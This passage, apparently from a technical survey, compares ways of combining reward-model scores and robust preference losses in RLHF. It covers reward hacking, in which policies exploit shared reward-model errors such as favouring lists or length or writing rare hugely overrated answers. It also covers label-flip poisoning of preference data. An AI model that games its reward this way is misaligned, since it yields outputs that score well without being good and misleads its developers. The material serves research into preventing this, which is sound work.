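The mean ranks A, the bad answer, first. The median, the minimum and the variance penalty all rank B above A, but the minimum also ranks A above C, and the variance penalty puts C only just ahead of A. Only the median handles an error in either direction. The minimum can still work when four of the five scores are too high, but a single score that is far too low gives a good answer a low result.

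Underrating some good answers may be acceptable, because training pushes the model towards overrated answers but merely misses underrated ones. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) argues that scores that are too low do less harm over a long training run than scores that are too high. The paper still rejects optimising only for the worst case, because this tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere and depends heavily on which reward models are in the set. Its objective is a weighted average of performance under one main reward model and under the least favourable one.

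Searching over many answers also weakens the median's protection. Suppose each of five reward models independently overrates 10% of bad answers. The median overrates an answer only if at least three of the five do, which happens for 0.86% of bad answers. Among 64 bad answers, the chance that the median overrates at least one is 42%. For the minimum, which overrates an answer only if all five models do, the chance is about 0.06%. A combined score should be judged by whether the answers it ranks highest are good, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly defines the hacking of a combined reward as a property of the combination, not of any single score.

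The median and the minimum also need scores with a common zero. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so each reward model may add its own constant to its scores for a prompt. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, because they shift every answer's mean equally. But suppose five models add −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, and their scores otherwise differ by less than 5. Then the median is always the third model's score and the minimum is always the first model's, so in each case the other four models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. Standardising each model's scores over a whole dataset would not be enough, because the constants can vary from prompt to prompt.

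### The 2023 experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, but not the median. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In some runs they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

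With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the large model's final score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a small Kullback–Leibler penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

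Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and included the median among their ways of combining scores. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each size and fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them build some ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The next table shows how often, in per cent, the answer chosen by best-of-n beat one from the starting model, according to a larger T5 reward model. It covers the largest ensembles, choosing among 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies from a chat assistant.

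| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning differs | Summaries, pretraining differs | Assistant, fine-tuning differs | Assistant, pretraining differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The average single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies. For summaries, different pretraining helped more than any change in the rule for combining scores. The mean got a higher average score than the median in all twelve combinations of task, model size and ensemble type. One model probably rarely made a large error alone, so the median's lower efficiency outweighed its robustness. With independent Gaussian errors, the median of five scores has a variance of 0.287σ² and the mean 0.2σ², so the median of five scores is about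 as accurate as the mean of 3.5. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only on summaries with smaller reward models.

The reinforcement learning results don't show whether the mean or the median is better. With the largest reward models, separately pretrained, and the weakest penalty, the summariser trained on the median scored 2.43, against 2.37 for the mean and 1.73 for a single reward model. On assistant replies, the mean scored higher, at 2.65 against 2.61. With the smallest reward models, ensembles that shared a pretraining run failed. Under the median, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the summariser's score from −0.51 to −1.94, below the −1.78 of a single reward model.

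### Errors that every reward model shares

Every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles gave higher scores to some unwanted changes in the outputs, so a robust rule had no outlying score to discount. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% of replies after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

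A little algebra shows how much this matters. Write each model's error as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all K models and uᵢ is model i's own. If each total error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/K).

If the errors of K reward models each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K. With K = 5, this is 0.2σ² when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.84σ² when ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.8σ², and averaging five models reduces it only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would.

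The median does no better, because when every score rises by c, so does the median. In the Gaussian case with ρ = 0.8, the variance of its error is 0.86σ². The minimum and the penalised mean also rise by c, the latter because adding a constant to every score leaves their variance unchanged. Any translation-equivariant rule keeps the shared error in full.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If five models each give an answer 3, its quality may be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Every statistic of the scores is the same in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a human judgement or an exact check of a mathematical answer. Outside evidence has errors too. If the reference is another learned model, its noise affects every measured error and looks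 like an error the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but they used a learned reference, so the true number could be higher.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is still a partial warning that their average is wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, with a language model in place of human annotators. The ensemble's average preference was wrong in 24.3% of new comparisons. It was wrong in 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement and 8.0% of the tenth with the least. In a separate test on newly generated pairs of answers, the ensemble was wrong on 34.3% of pairs, but only 4.4% of all pairs were both wrong and above a threshold set to flag the tenth with the most disagreement. A developer who checked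 only flagged pairs would have missed about 87% of the errors, though some of the missed pairs may have been near ties.

Reward models from different companies might share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) tests this on grade-school mathematics by averaging the judgements of evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. It reports that averaging gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but that with extended training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

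Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules on the same scores, again without the median. Five evaluators scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and exact checking showed which answers were correct. The mean found a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum, the variance penalty and a set of weights based on the errors' covariance each found one for 13. Every rule failed on most of the 44 problems that had at least one correct answer. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, and 120 problems are too few to detect a modest difference between rules. Averaging the five evaluators' scores did beat using a single evaluator, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

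### What the newer theory assumes

Until recently the choice between the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty was mostly trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays a price of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p. The lowest achievable total of expected reward and price is

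r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over p. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst score and r̃ becomes the minimum. If p is Gaussian, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

With a β of 1, which matches the λ of 0.5 in the table of three answers, the full formula gives −0.50 for A, 0.96 for B and −5.39 for C. The variance penalty gave A −6.31, which is lower than any of A's five scores. The penalty is based on Gaussian uncertainty, so one very high score implies that equally extreme low scores are plausible. The full formula avoids this problem, but one very low score still dominates the result. The median is not a special case of the formula, because r̃ never exceeds the mean and the median can, as it does for C.

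The derivation also assumes that the spread of the scores reflects their likely error, which fails when the reward models share errors. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, even without shared errors, a variance estimated from five Gaussian scores has a relative error of about 71%. They set β equal to the weight of the penalty on the language model's drift, which leaves one less parameter to tune, but they acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

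For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble's mean score overstates the quality of the chosen answer. Apart from any error shared by all answers to the prompt, the expected excess is at most √(2v ln n), where v is the variance of the mean's error if the errors are Gaussian. With 64 answers, the bound is 2.9σ for one reward model, 1.3σ for five uncorrelated ones and 2.6σ for five with ρ = 0.8. The proof requires that the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and average zero over the answers searched. Reinforcement learning can break the second condition as the language model learns which errors raise its reward.

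Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as more reward models are averaged, the true reward of an optimally trained language model approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of reward models, so four times as many would halve it. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward models are drawn independently from one distribution whose average is exactly the true reward. The last assumption excludes errors that all the reward models share, such as overvaluing lists, which averaging would not remove. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

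An ensemble's disagreement can also control how much training changes the language model, instead of lowering the reward. Banerjee and colleagues penalise changes in an answer's probability more heavily when its reward is more uncertain. They prove that this makes training less likely to leave the model worse than it started, under the same or a tighter limit on change. In a toy problem with three possible answers, that risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes the reward errors are Gaussian and independent across answers, but a reward model that overrates one list will probably overrate other lists.

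### Rare, very large errors

Rare but enormous errors are a further danger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the Kullback–Leibler penalty on drift can fail completely if the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s.

A model can raise its average reward while diverging little from the starting model if it very occasionally writes a vastly overrated answer. Suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/t³ of writing an answer with a reward above t. To raise the average reward by about 10, the model can write answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. If a is the new probability of such answers and q the old one, the divergence is roughly a ln(a/q) − a, or 0.15 here. With rewards above a million, one answer in 100,000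 is enough, and the divergence is 0.0003. Larger errors give the same gain with less divergence, so the average reward can grow as large as one likes while the penalty shrinks towards zero. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

With a light tail, moving even a few answers to very high rewards requires a large divergence. If the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), moving 1% of answers above 1,000 requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the divergence penalty can raise true quality indefinitely. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

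In theory, an ensemble helps less here than one might hope. If five reward models have independent errors with the 1/t³ tail, the median exceeds 1,000 only when at least three of them do, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, compared with 10⁻⁹ for a single model. But the divergence depends on the logarithm of this probability, so raising the median reward by 10 requires a divergence of only 0.54, up from 0.15. With rewards above a million, the required divergence is 0.0011, and it approaches zero as the rewards grow. Even the minimum of five heavy-tailed errors has a heavy tail. If p is the tail probability of one error, e^(sx)p⁵ equals (e^(sx/5)p)⁵, which also grows without limit. The median could still give considerable protection in practice, since ordinary training is very unlikely to find an answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁶, but it gives none if the models share the huge errors.

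Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with very high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. These tests are two years old and covered only two reward models, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even if the tails are heavy, the disastrous policy is only one of many that score well, and training may not find it.

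Limiting the reward for each individual answer removes the problem, as with the bounded rewards in the section on baselines. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average reward makes it worse, because once the average nears its cap, the model gains most by reducing the penalty, which it can do most easily through rare, huge errors.

The other option is to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a penalty that rises more when a model makes very rare answers common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi divergence of order above 1. At order 2, the penalty for the move to rewards above 1,000 is about ln(a²/q), or 11.5, compared with 0.15 under Kullback–Leibler. For the move to rewards above a million, it is 18.4 compared with 0.0003. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average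 reward bounded if the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws like 1/t³. The guarantee limits how far the reward model's score can rise, but a model within the divergence limit can still favor answers that every reward model moderately overrates.

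## Outlying labels in preference data

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same labeling mistakes, and no rule for combining their scores can remove those mistakes. Averaging also happens earlier, when a developer fits one reward function to all the comparisons. Where labels conflict, the fitted function is a compromise between them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single reward model as forced to average incompatible signals. How far wrong labels shift this compromise depends on the loss function.

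### How hard one comparison pulls

The margin m is the reward of the labelled winner minus the reward of the labelled loser. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is −ln σ(m), and its slope is −σ(−m). Training therefore pushes the margin up with weight σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If the model scores the labelled winner 3 higher than the loser, the weight is 0.05. If the label is reversed, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.95. The wrong label has about 20 times the weight of the correct one, but no label can have a weight above 1.

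This bound covers only part of the effect. A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of features h, the hidden state, by a vector of weights w. The gradient for w is

−σ(−m)(h_winner − h_loser).

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the length of this gradient is σ(−m) times the length of the feature difference. The loss does not limit the length of the feature difference.

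Suppose the reward is w times a single feature. In 100 comparisons the answers differ by 1 in this feature, and the answer with more of it wins 73% of the time, so the fitted w is 1. Adding one comparison with a wrong label lowers w to 0.96 if its answers also differ by 1, but to 0.16 if they differ by 20. As the difference grows without limit, w approaches zero, so a single wrong label can nearly remove the feature from the reward. w can't go far below zero, because the model would then predict the wrong label and that comparison would have almost no further effect on the fit.

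The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, with β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y, where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant. Most of the remedies below have a DPO version.

### Unlikely labels and wrong ones

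A label that favors the lower-reward response isn't necessarily wrong, since the Bradley–Terry model gives that response some chance of being preferred. Such noise averages out, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. Of those labels, 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. Even random labels do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.757.

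Random flips beyond the expected noise bias the fit. If a share ε of labels is flipped, an answer that should win with probability p wins with probability (1−2ε)p + ε. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it wins 82% of the time and its fitted lead falls from 2.20 to 1.52. If ε is below one half and the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair, every lead shrinks but none changes sign. More data won't restore the leads because the share of wrong labels doesn't fall as a dataset grows, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

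A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage. Write L(m) for the ordinary loss. Robust DPO (rDPO), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, minimises

[(1−ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1−2ε).

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. The denominator reaches zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information. An older variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), assumes each label is wrong with probability c and minimises (1−c)L(m) + cL(−m).

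cDPO and rDPO do little about individual outliers. Differentiating their losses shows that cDPO subtracts c from every comparison's weight and rDPO adds ε/(1−2ε), so a grossly wrong label gets the same adjustment as a correct one. FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), instead estimates the probability that each comparison's label was flipped, and reverses the direction of training on that comparison when the probability exceeds one half. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, FA-DPO is consistent only if its model of these probabilities is correct.

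### R3M: a correction for each comparison

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M, a method that gives each comparison i its own correction δᵢ. R3M models the probability of the recorded label as σ(mᵢ + δᵢ), where σ is the logistic function and mᵢ is the reward of the response labeled as preferred minus the reward of the other. A positive δᵢ makes a surprising label more probable without changing the rewards. Unrestricted corrections could fit every label this way, so R3M adds an ℓ1 penalty, λ|δᵢ|, to each comparison's loss, which tends to set most corrections to exactly zero.

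Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the reward model fixed and finds the best δ for each comparison in the batch. It then holds these corrections fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward model. The first step has an exact solution. For positive δ, the slope of the penalised loss is λ − σ(−(m+δ)), which is zero when m + δ = ln((1−λ)/λ). Hence

δ = max{ln((1−λ)/λ) − m, 0},

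which agrees with the formula in the paper. In the second step, the comparison's weight is σ(−(m+δ)), which is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. R3M therefore caps every weight at λ, and the cap applies whenever the margin is below ln((1−λ)/λ). This is the same idea as Huber's estimator.

With λ = 0.1, the cap's threshold is 2.2, so R3M also adjusts correct labels on close pairs. Restricting the cap to labels that contradict the model's ranking requires a λ of at least 0.5, but then even the worst outlier keeps at least half of its weight. The cap also doesn't limit the feature difference, so one label can still have an unlimited effect.

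A low cap also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, many times. Ordinary fitting gives A a lead of 0.04 if it wins 51% of the time and 0.85 if it wins 70%. Capping the weights at λ = 0.1 gives leads of 2.24 and 3.11. The capped fit depends mostly on which answer has the majority and much less on the size of the majority, somewhat like a median of the votes.

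Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, which rules out a constant error rate such as 10%. With few enough wrong labels, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate as on clean data. However, the theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n comparisons but sums the penalties. Each comparison's penalty then has a weight of 1 relative to its loss, which makes every correction δ zero and reduces R3M to the ordinary fit. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary fitting recovers the true rewards when wrong labels are rare enough, but it gives no evidence that the corrections help.

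Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on preference labels corrupted in three ways, at three levels each. R3M had a higher average return than ordinary fitting in 26 of the 27 settings, though returns often varied widely across the ten runs. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels on the quarter of comparisons with the clearest correct answer. Robots trained with ordinary fitting then earned 8% to 21% of the return achieved by training on the true reward, compared with 16% to 26% for R3M.

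The paper also applied R3M to DPO on two human-labelled datasets without adding errors, training Llama-2 7B and using a Claude model as judge. The win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% with DPO to 64.1% with R3M on dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training once, discarding comparisons with low margins and training again did slightly better than R3M on summaries, at 62.6%, but much worse on dialogue, at 55.1%.

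R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. The low rate on dialogue suggests that λ was above 0.5 there. With a lower λ, R3M would have given a positive δ to every pair that the model ordered against its label, and few models order 99% of such pairs as labelled. If λ was above 0.5, the gain on dialogue came from a fairly mild cap.

### Losses that ignore gross outliers

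Under a cap, a wrong label keeps pulling however implausible it is. A redescending loss goes further, with an influence function that returns to zero for extreme points. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose one called Hölder-DPO. It multiplies a comparison's influence by σ(m)^γ, where σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and γ is a positive constant. With their default of γ = 2, the loss they use in training is

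2σ(m)³ − 3σ(m)²

for each comparison, and its weight is 6σ(m)²σ(−m)².

The proof assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, so it does not address large feature differences. In practice the loss may handle many of these too. At w = 1, the wrong label in the one-feature example has a margin of −20, and its weight is so small that the large feature difference hardly matters. The loss would not protect against a large feature difference that barely affects the margin.

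Fujisawa and colleagues also state that no earlier DPO variant is redescending. That seems to be wrong for Dr. DPO, whose loss is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′), where m is the margin and β′ is a positive constant. In its gradient, each comparison has a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′)σ(−m), which also goes to zero as the margin becomes very negative.

These are the weights for four margins, with c, ε and λ all set to 0.1. The Dr. DPO row uses β′ = 1 and leaves out a factor common to all comparisons in a batch.

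| Loss | m = 3 | m = 0 | m = −3 | m = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or DPO | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| cDPO | −0.053 | 0.400 | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| rDPO | 0.172 | 0.625 | 1.078 | 1.123 |
| R3M | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.012 | 0.375 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

The last two rows give the same weight to margins of 3 and −3, and this symmetry protects against randomly flipped labels. With γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO losses for a label and its opposite add up to −1. Flipping a random share ε of the labels therefore multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant. This leaves the best-fitting model unchanged, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. Dr. DPO has the same property at β′ = 1, if the average covers the whole dataset. The drawback is that the size of a majority no longer matters. If A beats B 51%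 of the time, the expected loss keeps falling as the model's margin for A grows, so only the limits of training keep that margin finite.

The tests mostly used random flips, where this symmetry should help. Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level, over ten runs. With 40% of labels flipped in a multilingual chat dataset, it also had the highest win rates on two larger models:

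| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

### How many labels are wrong?

Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of wrong labels, ε. If these labels have almost no influence, the model is in effect fitted to a fraction 1 − ε of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scale factor to the model, compute its best value from the fitted probabilities, and subtract it from 1 to estimate ε. They then flag that share of the comparisons, starting with the least probable labels. The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption fails for close pairs, since a flipped label on a 60–40 pair still has a probability of 40%.

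On the film reviews, the estimates were accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, and then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the default γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24%, although 93% of the flagged labels were wrong. Other values of γ between 1 and 8 gave estimates from 25% to 44%. On a cleaned version of Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human preferences between assistant replies, the estimates were nearly exact.

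Three methods give very different estimates of the share of outlying labels in the original HH data. R3M flagged 1.2%, and Hölder-DPO estimates about 25%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flagged 39% with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Nobody knows the true share. R3M's figure depends on λ and Hölder-DPO's on γ. Pan and colleagues model the score of each answer separately, so their figure may partly reflect how hard it is to tell from one answer alone whether it beat another. They flagged 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, which is close to the share expected if the labels were unpredictable.

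Removing the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH raised the win rates of all the methods tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This is good evidence that the flagged comparisons were unhelpful for training, but not that the annotators had made mistakes. When Fujisawa and colleagues read examples, they often found that both answers supplied information in response to a harmful request that a model should refuse, and annotators can reasonably disagree about which of two bad answers is worse.

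### Rare but valid preferences

A robust loss can also suppress unusual but correct labels. Suppose annotators usually prefer detailed answers, but for 1% of prompts, such as emergencies, a short answer is much better. A reward model that has learned the general pattern may give the labelled winners in these comparisons a margin of −3. Ordinary fitting gives these comparisons a weight of 0.95, which pushes the model to learn the exception. R3M with λ = 0.1 gives them a weight of 0.1, so they still have a steady influence on training, and the model can learn the exception if its features separate these prompts from the rest. Hölder-DPO gives them a weight of 0.012, which shrinks further if the model learns the general pattern more strongly. The model may then learn the exception only if it does so early, before the margins become very negative.

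Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge the assumption that the majority view is the target and minority opinions are noise. They consider it reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, but inappropriate for forming opinions or deliberating. The assumption is hard to avoid when the only evidence against a label is that the model assigns it a low probability. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that a correct label on a difficult comparison can also produce a high loss.

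### Extreme rewards and sum-to-zero regularisation

Capped and redescending losses change the weight σ(−m). Hong and colleagues study the other factor, the feature difference. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the margins of correctly ordered pairs. They found that the length of the last layer's weight vector stayed near 1 during training. The differences between winners' and losers' hidden states grew and became more varied, with a long right tail. They argue that this spread in the lengths of hidden states produces extreme rewards and makes reward models unreliable on new kinds of answers.

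Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the squared mean of all rewards in a batch to the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar penalty to give ensemble members a common zero, but applied it to each pair instead of the batch.

Hong and colleagues explain the penalty as a force on each answer in proportion to its own reward, which would indeed shrink outliers. Differentiating their formula gives something else. Every answer in a batch of B comparisons gets the same push, in proportion to the batch's mean reward divided by B. Rewards of 100 and −100 cancel and incur no penalty. Over random batches, the expected penalty before multiplying by λ is

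μ² + v/B,

where μ is the overall mean reward and v is the variance, across comparisons, of the average of the two rewards. The penalty thus discourages scores that are high or low for both answers to a prompt, but it doesn't directly limit the margin between them.

The penalty reduced the spread of hidden-state lengths in practice. Hong and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 51,000 comparisons, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. The penalised models agreed best with this stronger model on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar language models. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the penalty with λ = 0.01 raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, while the overall score barely changed (70.1% and 70.0%).

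The reinforcement learning runs used λ = 0.001. The resulting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% without the penalty, and its answers were 39% shorter. The win-rate gain is small, but the shorter answers suggest that the reward model was harder to exploit through length. These tests varied the prompts and answers but not the share of wrong labels, so they don't show how much the penalty protects against outlying labels.

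### Comparisons on the same noisy labels

*CompassDPO* (2026) compares several of these losses on safety preferences with 0% to 30% of the labels flipped. All of them got worse as that share rose, but cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly than plain DPO, and Dr. DPO did best among the existing methods. That ordering fits the table of weights, where Dr. DPO is the only one of the four that gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. The paper's own method, which limits both the direction and the size of updates, did best overall.

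Pan and colleagues tested a broader set of methods, though not R3M or Hölder-DPO. They converted the scores in three datasets to binary labels, flipped some of them, and trained small networks on fixed embeddings. All 15 existing methods for handling noisy labels had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training. Their own SelectiveRM did best, but only narrowly:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best existing method | SelectiveRM |
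|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM works somewhat like a trimmed mean. It matches labelled answers to the model's predictions for answers with similar embeddings, and leaves out a fixed share of the data, the part that matches worst. The best share to leave out was close to the share of wrong labels, which is unknown in real data. The method would also discard an unusual but valid preference if it disagreed with its neighbours. Pan and colleagues caution that their approach could fail if an adversary makes wrong labels look consistent with one another.

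Deliberate attacks could defeat redescending losses in a similar way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* explains that once a model has fitted the flipped labels, the clean comparisons that contradict them can have the higher loss. A rule like Dr. DPO's may then give the clean labels less weight than the flipped ones.

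## One target for annotators who disagree in groups

Labels can also conflict because annotators want different things, and then no label need be wrong. Suppose that for 70% of people answer A beats answer B by 1 unit of reward, and for the other 30% B beats A by 3. A's mean lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the mean favours B. A's median lead is +1, so the median favours A. If a developer pools everyone's votes, A wins a share of

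0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−3) = 0.526,

and a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of ln(0.526/0.474), or about +0.10.

The pooled fit differs from the mean because votes understate strong preferences. Tripling a lead from 1 to 3 raises the chance of a vote only from 73% to 95%. It differs from the median because a strong preference still counts for somewhat more than a weak one. How close it comes to either depends on the size of the leads:

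| A's lead for the 70% and the 30% | Mean | Median | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 1 and −3 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 and −30 | −2 | 10 | 0.85 |

The logistic curve is almost straight when leads are small, so the fit follows the mean. With large leads, annotators almost always vote for the option they prefer, and the fit depends only on the 70–30 split. It then has the same sign as the median but stays at 0.85 however large the leads become.

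### Jumps between clusters

A median can jump between groups of nearly equal size, as the median baseline did. If 49% of people have a lead of +1 and 51% have −3, the median is −3. If the percentages are swapped, it is +1. A developer who samples annotators from an evenly divided population may get either value. The mean moves only from −1.04 to −0.96, but nobody has a lead near −1.

Whether a value between the clusters is a bad choice depends on what the developer averages. If half of users want replies of 50 words and half want 500, the mean of their favourite lengths is 275, which may please no one. Averaging their rewards for each length need not lead there. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who judge summaries:

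| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average reward ranks the medium summary, which is the compromise, last. But a pooled fit ranks it first, because it wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each of the other two.

### What pooled votes cannot reveal

A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.104 also gives A 52.6% of the votes. A's mean lead is +0.10 in this population but −0.2 in the 70–30 population. If each person labels one comparison anonymously, the two populations produce identical data, so no algorithm can determine from the labels which answer has the higher mean reward.

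Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the error in the mean can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators and two answers. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes and the annotators are equally represented. Both might prefer A by 0.41. Alternatively, one might prefer A by 10 and the other prefer B by 1.39, which gives A a mean lead of 4.3. Replacing the 10 with a million would greatly increase that lead but hardly change the votes. With two equal groups, the votes still determine the sign of the mean, because σ(x) + σ(y) exceeds 1 exactly when x + y exceeds 0. With unequal groups, they may not determine even the sign, as in the 70–30 case. Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking by mean reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of choice, not only Bradley–Terry.

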